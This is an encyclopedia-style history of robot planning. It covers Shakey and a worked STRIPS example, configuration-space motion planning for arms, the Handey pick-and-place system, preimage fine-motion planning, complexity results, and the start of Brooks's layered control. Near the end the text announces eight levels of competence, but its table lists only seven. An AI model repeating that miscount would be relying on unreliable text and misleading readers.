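# Symbolic planning, behaviour-based robotics and the rise of statistical learning in robotics

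## Background: how early robots planned their actions

Symbolic planning, behaviour-based robotics and statistical learning are three approaches to controlling robots. A symbolic planner uses a description of the world written in logic to search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. A behaviour-based robot runs many simple modules in parallel, each of which turns sensor readings into motor commands, and has no central description of the world. Statistical learning fits the parameters of a model to data, where engineers would otherwise write the rules by hand. Symbolic planning was the dominant approach from the late 1960s. In the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several others rejected it and began to build behaviour-based robots. Since then, methods that estimate or learn from data have taken over most tasks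 that depend on noisy sensors.

A robot's control program has to turn sensor readings into movement that gets a job done. These readings are numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image, a distance from a range finder, or a count of wheel turns. The numbers contain errors, for example when a wheel slips and the count no longer matches the distance travelled. They also cover only what the sensors can reach at that moment, so they miss a box behind a wall, even if the robot has to fetch it.

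### Shakey and the sense-model-plan-act design

Until about 1985, most researchers divided the job of controlling a robot into stages. One program turned sensor data into a model of the world, a planner used the model and a goal to compute a plan, and another program carried out the plan. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, named this the sense-model-plan-act framework. Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls the same design sense-plan-act. Information flows only one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. Carrying out a plan resembles running a finished computer program, so any intelligence the robot has is in the planner. Brooks observed that this division also let people do research on planning without a robot, or even data from one.

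Shakey set the pattern for early robots that planned their actions. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, worked on it from 1966 to 1972 with money from the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the main technical reports. Two motors drove the wheels, one on each side. A movable head carried a television camera and an optical range finder, and "cat-whisker" touch sensors around the edge registered collisions. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, named for how much its camera shook when it moved. The team left out an arm to keep the mechanics simple (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *Shakey*, 2017), so the robot moved things by pushing them. Nearly all the computing happened on a large computer connected to the robot by radio.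 The second and more capable version of the system used a PDP-10 with 192K words of memory, less than one megabyte.

Shakey depended heavily on the rooms it worked in. SRI gave them light walls, an unmarked floor and a dark strip where the two met, and lit them evenly enough to remove most shadows. The only objects were large blocks and wedges. The team first painted some of their surfaces black for contrast, but black returned too little light to the range finder. They switched to red, which looked dark to the camera but reflected enough light for the range finder. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks argued that Shakey worked only because of this preparation, and that twenty years later no mobile robot operating in an ordinary office had matched everything Shakey did. In its own report, the SRI team judged its first step towards general machine vision "very small indeed".

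The computer built a list of logical statements from the camera images. `inroom(o1, r2)` records that object 1 is in room 2, `doorstatus(d1, open)` that door 1 is open, and `at(robot, 6.2, 10)` gives the robot's position in feet. The model also held an estimate of the possible error in that position, and the estimate grew with every movement. Once it passed a set tolerance, a vision routine photographed a nearby feature, such as a door jamb, worked out the robot's actual position and corrected the entry. So the designers knew that the sensors and wheels were unreliable, but they dealt with this below the level of the planner, which received a list of plain facts, each either present or absent.

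### A STRIPS plan, step by step

The planner was STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, define each action by three things: the preconditions that must hold before the robot can perform it, a delete list of facts that stop being true, and an add list of facts that become true. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give a small example, in which the robot has to fetch a box from the room next door by pushing it through the doorway. At the start the model contains these facts:

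- `INROOM(ROBOT, R1)`: the robot is in room 1.
- `INROOM(BOX1, R2)` and `BOX(BOX1)`: box 1 is in room 2, and it is a box.
- `CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2)`: door 1 connects rooms 1 and 2.
- `CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3)`: door 2 connects rooms 2 and 3.
- A general rule: a door that connects *x* to *y* also connects *y* to *x*.

The goal is that some box is in room 1. Two actions are available.

| | GOTHRU(door, from, to) | PUSHTHRU(box, door, from, to) |
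| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | The robot goes through the door | The robot pushes the box through the door |
| Preconditions | The robot is in *from*; the door connects *from* and *to* | The box and the robot are in *from*; the door connects *from* and *to* |
| Delete list | The robot's old room | The old rooms of the robot and the box |
| Add list | The robot is in *to* | The robot and the box are in *to* |

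The search starts at the goal and works backwards.

1. A theorem prover, a program that derives statements from other statements, tries to prove the goal from the facts. It fails, because the only box is in room 2. The proof could continue if the model contained `INROOM(BOX1, R1)`.
2. STRIPS looks through the add lists for an action that would supply this fact, and finds PUSHTHRU(BOX1, door, from, R1), with the door and the starting room still open. The preconditions of this push become the new subgoal: box 1 and the robot must be in the same room, and a door must connect that room to room 1.
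3. The facts almost satisfy the subgoal. Box 1 is in room 2, and door 1 connects room 2 to room 1 by the general rule. Only `INROOM(ROBOT, R2)` is missing. GOTHRU(door, from, R2) would add it, provided that the robot is in some room with a door to room 2.
4. That is true already, since the robot is in room 1 and door 1 leads to room 2. STRIPS now applies GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) to the model, deleting the robot's old location and adding the new one.
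5. In the changed model all the preconditions of the push hold. STRIPS applies PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1), after which box 1 is in room 1 and the theorem prover can derive the goal.

The finished plan is GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) followed by PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1). So far these moves have happened only in the model. The delete lists matter as much as the add lists, because without them the model would now show box 1 in both rooms.

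Here there was one sensible choice at every step. Usually several actions could supply a missing fact, and the search branches into a tree. STRIPS pursued promising branches in depth and stopped at the first plan that worked, which was not always the shortest. Asked to turn on a light switch that was out of reach, it returned a plan in which the robot climbs onto a box, climbs off again, pushes the box to the switch and climbs back on. (Shakey could neither climb boxes nor work switches, so this stayed on paper.)

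An action changes a few facts and leaves the rest unchanged. A description in pure logic has to state both, so it needs explicit rules even for obvious facts, such as that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating correctly and concisely what an action does not change.

An earlier planner by Cordell Green, also at SRI, had this problem, so after every move it might have to prove again that a box was still in its place. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, avoided such proofs by listing in each action's description only the facts that the action affects and having the program assume that every other fact carries over. This made planning for Shakey feasible, but in their retrospective Fikes and Nilsson called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and noted that many years passed before anyone gave it a satisfactory formal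 meaning. STRIPS also assumed that one action happens at a time, that actions take effect instantly, and that nothing changes except through the robot's own plan. If a person carries box 1 into room 3 while the robot is on its way through door 1, the model still places the box in room 2.

### How slowly it ran, and what happened when plans failed

In the tests of STRIPS that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, plans of four to six actions took between 66 and 123 seconds of computer time, most of it spent on theorem proving. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), Fikes and colleagues reported that a later version took about 3 minutes for a four-action plan and 14 minutes for one of seven actions. Those times include generalising each plan for reuse by replacing particular boxes and doors with variables. STRIPS could not solve one eleven-action problem from scratch, but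 it finished in about nine minutes when it used earlier plans as building blocks. A recent post with the same title as the 1972 paper describes work for the AAAI-26 conference that uses the same kind of generalisation to learn planning policies, and reports that they beat the previous state of the art.

Moving was even slower. According to Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, Shakey could make a plan and carry it out over several hours on a very good day. Edward Feigenbaum, a contributor to the account by Kuipers and colleagues, guessed that the robot travelled less than a kilometre in its working life.

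Shakey's plans were monitored as the robot carried them out. After each action, a program called PLANEX, which supervised the execution of plans made by STRIPS, checked which part of the plan the current facts still supported. It could skip steps that had become unnecessary, repeat a step that had failed, or call for a new plan if no part of the old one applied. In one experiment, the robot was supposed to pass through a second room into a third but found a box blocking the door between them. Because the stored plan had variables in place of particular doors, PLANEX could fill them in differently, and it sent the robot through a fourth room instead. Shakey is therefore a counterexample to the crudest complaint against planners, that they computed a plan once and then ran it regardless. PLANEX's monitoring was limited, though, because it treated sensor reports as correct. It did not allow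 for the possibility that a camera error had left a fact out of the model, and it did not trigger another observation when the evidence was unclear.

It also did nothing about changes that happened faster than the robot could plan. Brooks mentions a "gremlin" in the Shakey experiments, a person who secretly moved a block, usually once in a run of many hours. The robot might notice the change later, if it affected the current task. A corridor with people in it changes far more often. Gat points out that planning takes time, and the world may change meanwhile so that the plan no longer fits when it is ready. An action with an unexpected result can also cause the robot to carry out the later steps in the wrong circumstances. Gat calls the outcome "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to press its emergency stop button.

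### The Stanford Cart and Hilare

Two other mobile robots followed the same design. Hans Moravec worked on the Cart at Stanford University, and Georges Giralt, Raja Chatila and Marc Vaisset built Hilare in Toulouse. Brooks grouped them with Shakey. All three relied on computers outside the robot, ran in surroundings that people had at least partly arranged for them, and built a two- or three-dimensional model in which a planner laid out a path. Almost nothing in those surroundings moved. The one exception for the Cart was the sun, which shifted the shadows as it crossed the sky. The moving shadows disrupted the program that estimated the Cart's position and made the robot fail.

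Brooks called all of these early robots "excruciatingly" slow and blamed perception. He said most of the computing time went into processing sensor data and building the world model, and relatively little into planning and acting. He gave no timings, and STRIPS needed minutes to produce a single plan, so planning also took considerable time. But his claim could still be right, because Shakey's planner ran once for a task, or a few times if something went wrong, whereas the robot had to sense its surroundings repeatedly as it moved. If Brooks was right, a faster planner would have made these robots only slightly faster, and the weak point of the design was the world model on which the planner depended.

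Researchers had expected to solve the static case first and then go on to a world that moves, but none of the three systems got that far. Around 1984, several groups started to look for a different way to organise a robot. Their dispute with researchers who favoured planning soon overlapped with an AI winter, a period from about 1987 to the early 1990s when funding for AI and confidence in it were sharply reduced.

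### Two kinds of planning

Shakey already used two kinds of planning, though the debate often treated them as one. Symbolic planning chooses which actions to take and in what order. For example, STRIPS produced a plan for the robot to go through door 1 and then push the box back. Geometric planning chooses the movements that get the robot to a position without hitting anything. In Shakey, a lower-level routine did this using coordinates, treating every object as a circle to steer around.

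The geometric part of planning is fairly easy for a wheeled cart that pushes large blocks, but for an arm it can be most of the problem. The fact that a cup is on a shelf does not determine whether the elbow will hit the shelf above, or whether the fingers can close around the handle from that side. *Towards Task-Level Planning* (Erdmann, 1992) uses the example of putting a pencil into an electric sharpener, which in symbolic terms is one action with one effect. A person could do this by watching the pencil and correcting its aim, closing their eyes and feeling for the hole, memorising the scene and moving without feedback, or stabbing at the sharpener until the pencil goes in. These methods need different information and tolerate different errors, but a list of preconditions and effects does not distinguish between them.

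In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks placed the arm planners and the mobile robots in the same sense-model-plan-act framework, and wrote that one pass through the cycle could often take one to five minutes or more. This complaint about speed applies to both, and both kinds of search can grow too large for any computer, but their typical problems differ. The frame problem arises when a program reasons in logic about what an action leaves unchanged, so it hardly affects a program that computes a path for an arm among fixed obstacles. That program can fail because a part is a millimetre from its modelled position, an error too small to change any fact on a STRIPS list.

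## Planning arm motions from exact models, 1977 to 1992

A robot arm that carries a part from a conveyor to a fixture must keep its hand, its elbow and the part clear of everything nearby. In the factories of the early 1980s, a worker usually ensured this by moving the arm to each position in turn while the controller recorded the joint angles for later replay. Lozano-Pérez (1983), in *Robot Programming*, calls this method guiding. It was good enough for spot welding and painting, but a guided program is a fixed sequence without conditions or computations, so the arm cannot adjust to a part that arrives askew. Researchers in manipulation planning wanted people to specify only where each part should end up, and a program to compute the motions from geometric models of the arm and its surroundings.

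Tomás Lozano-Pérez and his colleagues and students at MIT did much of this work. It followed two lines, and Erdmann traces both to weaknesses of Shakey. Some researchers turned to geometry, because symbolic descriptions like Shakey's were too coarse for fitting complicated parts together. Others looked for better ways to handle errors in sensing and movement. In the early 1980s, a new method combined the two lines by planning with both geometry and error bounds.

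### Configuration space

A round robot of radius *r* hits an obstacle whenever its centre comes within *r* of the obstacle. A planner can therefore enlarge every obstacle by *r* on all sides and shrink the robot to a single point, its centre. The point stays outside the enlarged obstacles exactly when the robot stays clear of the real ones. Two crates 50 cm apart leave a 10 cm gap for the centre of a robot with a radius of 20 cm. If the radius is 30 cm, the enlarged crates overlap and the robot cannot pass between them.

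The point moves in configuration space, which has one dimension for each way the robot can move. IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2012) dates its use for collision-free planning to work by Lozano-Pérez and Wesley in 1977. Lozano-Pérez (1981), in *Automatic Planning of Manipulator Transfer Movements*, credits earlier papers on obstacle avoidance with the trick of treating a moving object as a point, and extends it to polygons and polyhedra. Take a convex shape A that keeps its orientation, choose one corner as its reference point, and measure the other corners from there. The enlarged version of a convex obstacle B is then

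`CO(B) = convex hull of all points b − a`

where *b* runs through the corners of B and *a* through the corners of A. (The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.) For example, a square robot of side 2 turns a parallel square obstacle of side 4 into one of side 6.

Once the robot is treated as a point, its shortest route among polygons is a series of straight segments that bend only at corners of the enlarged obstacles. The program takes these corners, the start and the goal, links every pair that a straight line can join without passing through an obstacle, and searches the resulting graph for the shortest route. Lozano-Pérez pointed out that such a route runs along the edges of obstacles, so a small error in the model can cause a collision.

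An object that can turn needs extra dimensions. A rigid solid has six, three for position and three for orientation, and the enlarged obstacles become curved bodies that are hard to compute. The 1981 program approximated them by dividing the object's rotation into ranges of angles. For each range, it took the volume that the object sweeps out while turning through those angles and treated it as a solid that does not turn. A path that is clear for the swept volume is also clear for the object, but the swept volume is bigger than the object, so the program can miss a tight path.

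For an arm, the dimensions are the joint angles. If an arm has two joints and moves in a plane, a square map can show its whole configuration space, with one angle along each side. Opposite edges of the map represent the same positions because a full turn returns a joint to where it started. A post within reach of the arm appears on the map as a forbidden region, which contains every pair of angles at which the upper arm or forearm touches the post. To plan a motion, the program looks for a path from one point on the map to another that avoids every such region.

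### What six joints cost

Shrinking the robot to a point makes the problem easier to state, but the space the program has to search is still enormous. A joint that can turn all the way round has 360 settings if the map uses steps of one degree. Two such joints give 129,600 cells, and three give about 47 million. Six joints, a common number for an industrial arm, give 360^6, or about 2 × 10^15. A computer that checked a million cells a second for collisions would need 69 years to fill in the map. Steps of ten degrees reduce the number of cells to about 2 billion, but narrow gaps then disappear from the map.

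Nobody filled in the whole map. Lozano-Pérez (1986), in *A Simple Motion Planning Algorithm for General Robot Manipulators*, builds it one joint at a time:

1. Ignore everything beyond the first link and find the ranges of angles at which this link hits nothing.
2. Divide those ranges into steps. For each step, find the free ranges of the second link, and continue outwards in the same way.
3. If a link collides at some setting, skip all settings of the joints beyond it.
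4. For the last joint, compute the angles at which the link starts and stops touching an obstacle, and store the free ranges between them.
5. Merge neighbouring free ranges into regions and search for a chain of regions that connects the start to the goal.

An example with two joints and steps of two degrees took six seconds on a Symbolics 3600, a computer built to run the programming language Lisp. To simplify the problem for a six-joint Puma arm with a three-fingered hand, Lozano-Pérez's program first planned a path for the first three links, treating the wrist, hand and load as a simple box. It then planned in all six dimensions only to connect the ends of this path to the actual start and goal.

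He concluded that such planners could be fast enough for practical use, and quicker than a person programming the robot interactively. But he conceded that planning time grows rapidly with the number of joints, and that this is probably unavoidable for any general planner. The shortcut for the Puma, which treats the hand as a box for most of the path, works around this problem when the arm has room to move. In a cramped space, the box may not fit where the hand would.

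### Handey

Handey was the most complete system to come out of this work. Lozano-Pérez, Jones and colleagues (1987), in *Handey*, describe a robot that finds a given part in an unsorted pile, picks it up and puts it down at a commanded position. An operator supplied models of the part, of the arm and of every fixed object around it, all of them polyhedra (solids with flat faces), together with the position where the part should go. Handey did the rest:

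1. It measured the pile with structured light. A projector casts a known pattern, such as a stripe, and a camera to one side records where the pattern lands. The shift in the pattern gives the distance to each surface, and the result is a depth map.
2. It located the part in the pile.
3. It chose a grasp that the hand could reach.
4. It planned a collision-free motion to the part, and another to carry it to its destination.

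Handey needed exact models only of the part it was moving and of everything fixed. It could keep its fingers away from the other objects in the pile by using the depth map, which recorded their surfaces without identifying the objects. Handey therefore worked without the complete description of its world that people sometimes assume planners from this period needed.

The third step could make the fourth impossible. Other objects in the pile may leave only one side of a part exposed, and a hand gripping that side may be in the way when the part goes into its fixture. The wrist may also be unable to turn far enough. In such cases Handey put the part down on a table and picked it up again with a different grasp. *Regrasping*, by Tournassoud, Lozano-Pérez and Mazer, explains how it planned this. Two flat, parallel fingers can hold a polyhedron by two parallel faces, by a face and a parallel edge,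 or by a face and a corner. Each possibility forms a class of grasps, and a single angle describes the direction the fingers point. The program then lists the faces on which the part can stand without toppling, which are those with the centre of mass above them. For each face, a single angle describes how the part is turned on the table.

The planner combines the two lists in a grid. A cube has three pairs of parallel faces to hold it by and six faces to stand on, so its grid has 18 cells. Each cell contains the combinations of the two angles at which the fingers do not overlap the part or the table and the arm's joints stay within their limits. Two grasps that share a placement can follow each other, because the hand can set the part down with one and pick it up with the other. The search starts from the grasp needed at the destination and works backwards to the grasp available in the pile.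 STRIPS also searched backwards from its goal, but it used logical facts where this planner uses ranges of angles. In one run the robot picked up an L-shaped part from among other objects, laid it on the table, gripped it from another side and completed the assembly.

Lozano-Pérez, Jones and colleagues report in *Task-level planning of pick-and-place robot motions* (1989) that Handey had carried out dozens of operations with a variety of parts in fairly complex surroundings. A book on the system followed in 1992. Its publisher's synopsis, which the bookseller Blackwell's reproduces, mentions parts ranging from wooden cubes to electric motors, commands for several types of industrial robot, and two arms working in the same space.

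Handey was limited to pick-and-place operations, in which the robot carries a part through free space and sets it down. Pushing a shaft into a bearing differs because the clearance may be smaller than the error in the arm's position. Lozano-Pérez had already written in his 1981 paper that his geometric method assumes highly accurate object positions and equally precise control of the arm, and that no realistic environment provides them.

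### Using contact to correct errors

Most factories tried to prevent errors. Feeders delivered each part to the same spot in the same orientation, and the arm moved to recorded positions with hardly any sensing. Lozano-Pérez complained in *Robot Programming* that this needed special equipment for every new product and wasted the versatility of robots. The alternative was to have the arm touch objects and use the contact to correct its position.

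In a guarded move, the arm travels in a given direction until a sensor registers an event, usually a collision. To set a cover on a pump housing, the robot lowers the cover until the wrist sensor measures a certain upward force. The program does not need the exact height of the housing, because the robot finds it by contact. Afterwards the arm's position relative to the housing is accurate, at least vertically.

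In a compliant motion, the arm yields to contact forces. One way to achieve this is to make the arm behave like a spring with a different stiffness in each direction. To insert a peg into a hole, the program commands a straight movement along the hole's axis to a point slightly below the bottom, and keeps the sideways stiffness low. If the peg is 2 mm off centre, a sideways stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre presses it against the wall with 200 newtons, and it may well jam. At 1 newton per millimetre, the force is 2 newtons and the wall can guide the peg in.

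Another design is the generalised damper. Mason (1983), in *Automatic Planning of Fine Motions*, uses it because it makes contact easy to predict:

`f = B(v − s)`

Here *s* is the commanded velocity, *v* the actual velocity, *f* the external force, and *B* a matrix of damping factors. In free space *f* is zero and the arm moves exactly as commanded. Against a surface, the arm loses the part of its velocity that points into the surface and slides along the surface with the rest, unless friction stops it. With a friction coefficient μ, the arm sticks if the angle between its commanded direction and the perpendicular to the surface is smaller than arctan μ, and slides if the angle is larger.

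Both kinds of motion worked, and laboratories had used them since the 1960s and 1970s, though force feedback was still slower and less reliable than a purely mechanical solution, such as the flexible wrist that Draper Laboratory designed for tight insertions. It was harder to decide which motion to use, in which direction and when to stop. Programmers made these decisions by hand for every task, and Lozano-Pérez notes that error checks made up most of the statements in many robot programs. A robot had no response to a problem its programmer had not foreseen. Smith and Gini (1986), in *Reliable Real-time Robot Operation Employing Intelligent Forward Recovery*, write that the robots of their day typically failed when they met even a small error.

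### Skeleton strategies and Brooks's plan checker

Peg insertions resemble one another, so a first step towards automating them was to store the general sequence of motions and leave blanks for the details. Lozano-Pérez, in *The Design of a Mechanical Assembly System* (1976), and Russell Taylor, in work from that year, developed such skeleton strategies. A skeleton might be to approach the hole, tilt the peg, lower it until it made contact and then straighten it. A program then related the blanks, such as the angle of tilt, to estimates of the errors in the particular task.

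Brooks extended this approach in 1982 with a plan checker, which took an existing plan and a geometric model of the parts and calculated how errors would accumulate from step to step. It used algebraic symbols instead of numbers, so it could also run the calculation in reverse. Suppose a hole leaves 1 mm to spare on each side, the arm can be off by 0.4 mm, and the part can slip by 0.3 mm in the grip. The checker can add these errors to the uncertainty in the hole's position and test whether the total stays below 1 mm. It can also work backwards to find that the hole's position must be accurate to 0.3 mm. If the fixture cannot guarantee this, the checker adds a sensing step to the plan or a constraint on the earlier steps.

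Brooks had therefore worked on manipulation planning himself before he rejected it. In 1983 he published *Planning Collision Free Motions for Pick and Place Operations*, which presents an algorithm for finding paths for arms with five or six rotating joints in tightly cluttered workspaces. He also wrote a paper with Lozano-Pérez on configuration space. Lozano-Pérez later called the algorithm's results impressive but the algorithm itself fairly complex. As late as 1987, when Brooks was already building robots without central models, he was a reader of a doctoral thesis on planning with uncertainty by Bruce Donald, one of Lozano-Pérez's students.

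In 1984 Dufay and Latombe made an early attempt to have a program learn how to handle errors. Their system recorded what happened when a robot carried out its plans, and generalised from these records to improve the plans. Erdmann mentions it as a side branch. In his view, all the work up to this point treated uncertainty "merely as an irritant" that could ruin a plan made without regard to it.

### Preimages

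Lozano-Pérez, Mason and Taylor (1984), in *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots*, accounted for errors during the search. Their method needs a goal and a bound on each kind of error. For each direction in which the arm could move, the planner computes a preimage, the set of starting positions from which that motion is certain to reach the goal despite any errors within those bounds. From these positions, the robot must also be able to tell that it has arrived. If some preimage contains every position where the robot might start, a single motion solves the task. Otherwise the planner takes a preimage as its new goal and looks for a motion that is certain to end there.

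Take a point that has to enter a slot 10 mm wide in a flat, horizontal surface. The commanded direction is straight down, but the actual heading can be off by up to 5 degrees. After a descent of *d* millimetres the point may have drifted sideways by *d* × tan 5°. If it starts above the middle of the slot it has 5 mm to spare on each side, so success is certain only if

`d × tan 5° ≤ 5 mm, which gives d ≤ 5 / 0.0875 ≈ 57 mm`

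If the motion starts 2 mm off centre, the nearer side of the slot is 3 mm away and the limit drops to 34 mm. Above the surface, the preimage of this motion is a triangle as wide as the slot at the bottom, with its tip 57 mm up. The triangle is smaller for a real peg. If the peg is 8 mm wide and does not turn, its reference point has a slot 2 mm wide in configuration space, and the guaranteed distance shrinks to about 11 mm.

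If the point starts 200 mm above the slot, it may miss by 17 mm, so no straight move down is safe. The planner can use the surface instead. In this example, the arm sticks when it pushes within 15 degrees of the perpendicular, so, allowing for the heading error, any command more than 20 degrees from straight down is certain to make it slide. If the point is on the surface to the right of the slot and the command is down and to the left at 45 degrees, the point slides left, goes over the edge and continues to the bottom, sliding along the far wall if it touches it. The preimage of this second motion therefore includes the whole stretch of surface to the right of the slot, which is an easy target for the first motion. If the planner aims the first motion 30 mm to the right of the slot, the point lands between 12 and 48 mm to the right, and the second motion reliably takes it into the slot from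 anywhere in that range.

Mason worked through a similar case with heading errors of up to 15 degrees and showed that two motions are enough from anywhere in the plane. He also proved that his version of the planner finds a plan whenever one with a bounded number of motions exists. Nobody had implemented this version, and Mason warned that some of the sets it uses have no constructive definition and might not be computable.

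One reason is that the robot must recognise its goal. Suppose the goal is a marked patch 4 mm wide on a flat surface and the position sensor can be off by 3 mm. Even if the point is certain to slide across the patch, the robot cannot tell when to stop, because a reading at the exact centre could come from a point beside the patch. Erdmann (1984), in *On Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, separated reaching the goal from recognising it. He gave an algorithm for computing backprojections, the regions from which a motion is certain to reach the goal, and then studied which goals the robot can also recognise. Backprojections are much easier to compute, and they are often all a planner needs when the goal is the bottom of a slot, where the walls and floor stop the motion.

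### How hard planning is

Meanwhile, theorists were working out how long such computations must take in the worst case. Several of their results refer to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square or cube. The hardest problems in this class are called PSPACE-complete. Every known method for solving them can take exponential time, and most theorists believe no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it.

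John Reif showed in 1979 that planning collision-free motions for a robot with many moving parts is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. John Canny showed by 1988 that it is no harder, which made the problem PSPACE-complete. In 1987 Canny and Reif proved that planning compliant motions in three dimensions with uncertain control is hard for nondeterministic exponential time, so any algorithm for that problem provably takes exponential time on some inputs.

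Symbolic planning is also computationally hard. David Chapman proved in 1987 that planning with STRIPS-style actions is undecidable if the number of possible facts is unlimited, which means that no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. The problem is decidable if the list of facts is fixed and finite, but Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that it is still PSPACE-complete, even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

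These theorems concern the worst case and apply to any method guaranteed to give a correct answer for every input. Reif's proof uses robots whose number of joints grows with the problem, whereas a factory arm has about six. For a fixed number of joints, there are exact algorithms whose running time grows polynomially with the number of surfaces in the scene, although the exponent can be large. Lozano-Pérez's six-second example and Handey's dozens of operations are consistent with these results because typical scenes are far easier than the worst ones. The theorems also apply to robots without planners, which may act quickly because they are not guaranteed to find a path whenever one exists.

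The results were most damaging to the preimage method, which was valuable because of its guarantees. Erdmann wrote in 1992 that researchers had had formal methods for dealing with uncertainty for about a decade, but that these methods required so much computation that working systems were nearly impossible to build. He also noted that if sensing is perfect, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan with a given number of steps exists, even when the motors are inaccurate. With imperfect sensing, the same question is PSPACE-complete for simple discrete tasks, and the best known bound for continuous tasks was doubly exponential.

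Sensing errors make planning much harder because they increase the number of cases a plan must cover. A robot that always senses its exact position needs one instruction for each position. If its sensors leave some doubt, the plan needs an instruction for each set of positions in which the robot might be. A space of only 100 cells has 2^100 such sets, or about 10^30.

### Exact models and poor vision

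The need for models was a more immediate obstacle to using systems like Handey outside the laboratory than the difficulty of computing preimages, which Handey avoided by not attempting guaranteed plans under uncertainty. *Robot Programming* describes the planners' goal as task-level programming, in which the user specifies what should happen to the objects, and states that this requires complete geometric models of the robot and its environment. A factory may have design data for its own products and fixtures, but a kitchen has none, so a planner there would need a measured model of every cup, cloth and bag, some of which change shape when the robot picks them up.

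Cameras could not supply these models. Lozano-Pérez reports that commercial vision systems in 1983 required parts not to touch each other. These systems could compute the centre of an object's outline and its longest direction, which was enough to locate a flat part on a conveyor belt but not to determine the shape of an unfamiliar one. Handey's depth map improved on this considerably because it worked on a jumbled pile, but it was useful for finding the part only because an operator had already supplied the part's exact shape.

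Some engineers doubted that so much geometry was necessary. *Rethinking synthesis of fine-motion strategies* (1989), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, disputes the assumption by Lozano-Pérez, Mason and Taylor that such strategies depend on fine details of the parts. It cites recent work on insertions and grasping in which the robot reacted to measured forces, and argues that such actions need only a very rough description of shape. That is plausible for a round peg, where pushing gently and following the forces works for many sizes. It is less clear for parts with teeth or notches, which can jam in a position where the forces are much like those of a successful insertion.

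Others tried to combine symbolic and geometric planners. In *Spar*, Hutchinson and Kak (1990) present an assembly planner with three kinds of goals. Operational goals concern which part to attach next, geometric goals specify exactly where it must go, and uncertainty-reduction goals limit the size of errors at each step. The resulting plans include sensing operations as well as movements. A symbolic planner like STRIPS had only operational goals.

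### Plans that may fail

The preimage method returns nothing if no plan is certain to succeed, which is often the case. If the hole might be smaller than the peg because of a manufacturing fault, no motion can guarantee insertion. A worker would try the insertion, notice that the peg does not fit and put it aside. Donald (1987), in *Error Detection and Recovery for Robot Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, set out to make a planner that could do the same.

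Donald first represented inaccuracies in the model as extra dimensions. If the width of the hole is uncertain, it becomes another coordinate of configuration space, which the robot's motions cannot change. Each possible width is a slice of this larger space, and the robot does not know which slice it is in. He then required a plan only to reach the goal or fail in a way that the robot can recognise, rather than to guarantee success. He used the word "error" only for cases in which the goal is out of reach or the robot cannot tell that it has reached it. Hitting the surface beside the hole is not an error, because a plan can provide for it.

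His planner, LIMITED, handled a restricted range of problems, including meshing two flat gears. The robot holds gear A. Gear B can turn about its centre, but its orientation is unknown, and the camera's view may be blocked. LIMITED produced a plan with two motions. The robot pushes A into B until the movement stops, then tries to rotate A. If A turns while staying in contact with B, the gears have meshed. If A sticks or loses contact, the robot reports failure and can try again. The second motion serves mainly to test for meshing, which the robot cannot sense directly but can infer from the forces when it tries to rotate A.

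Donald remarked that simply ramming the gears together is already a good probabilistic strategy. In 1990 Erdmann developed this idea in a study of randomised strategies. If a robot can recognise success and a failed attempt does no damage, it can vary its actions at random and keep trying. Suppose each attempt to insert a peg has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others. On average the robot needs five attempts, and the chance that ten in a row fail is about 11%. The planner does not have to know exactly where the hole is. As Erdmann explains, random variation makes the result depend less on details that are missing from the model or wrong in it. The method is unsuitable if a bad attempt can break the part or leave the robot stuck.

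Erdmann's next proposal, from 1992, started from the result that planning is easy when sensing is perfect. He suggested planning as if the sensors were perfect, then working out what information the plan uses and building a sensor to provide it. For example, suppose a point has to reach a small disc. A perfect sensor would report the point's coordinates, but a rough direction is enough, because any movement less than 90 degrees off course initially brings the point closer. If the sensor's bearing is off by up to 45 degrees and the motor's heading by up to 5, the total error is at most 50 degrees, and the point approaches the disc at no less than 64% of its speed. A better sensor makes it arrive sooner. Erdmann was testing the idea with a real arm on a part whose two pins have to enter two holes, using two sensors that each measured a direction to one of the holes.

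These replies dropped different parts of the original programme. Donald gave up the guarantee of success, the randomised strategies did without a fixed sequence of actions, and Erdmann, in his work on sensors, gave up the full description of the robot's position. All three kept a geometric model and a planner that works from it before the robot moves. Erdmann's list of ways to sharpen a pencil also includes one that uses neither. It has no notion of a pencil or sharpener and relies on a series of tightly coupled feedback loops to seek the pencil, grasp it and find the hole. By the time Erdmann wrote this, Brooks had been building robots on that principle for several years.

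## Brooks's layered reactive robots, 1984 to 1991

In September 1985, two years after his paper on collision-free paths for robot arms, Brooks published *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, which proposed a new way to organise a mobile robot's control program. He had tested it only in simulation, because the robot and its communication links were not yet complete. The journal version, published under the same title in March 1986, added the first results from the robot itself.

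### Dividing the controller by task

In a sense-model-plan-act robot, every action depends on all the stages. Brooks pointed out two practical problems with this design. The robot cannot run until someone has built every stage, and a change to one stage often forces changes in its neighbours. If the vision program starts to report round objects, for example, a planner with rules only for blocks needs new rules.

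Brooks divided the controller by what the robot should be able to do. He listed eight levels of competence:

| Level | What the robot can do |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Avoid contact with objects, whether they move or not |
| 1 | Wander around without hitting things |
| 2 | Explore, by picking out distant places that look reachable and heading for them |
| 3 | Build a map and plan routes from place to place |
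| 4 | Notice changes in the fixed surroundings |
| 5 | Reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them |
| 6 | Make and carry out plans that change the world |
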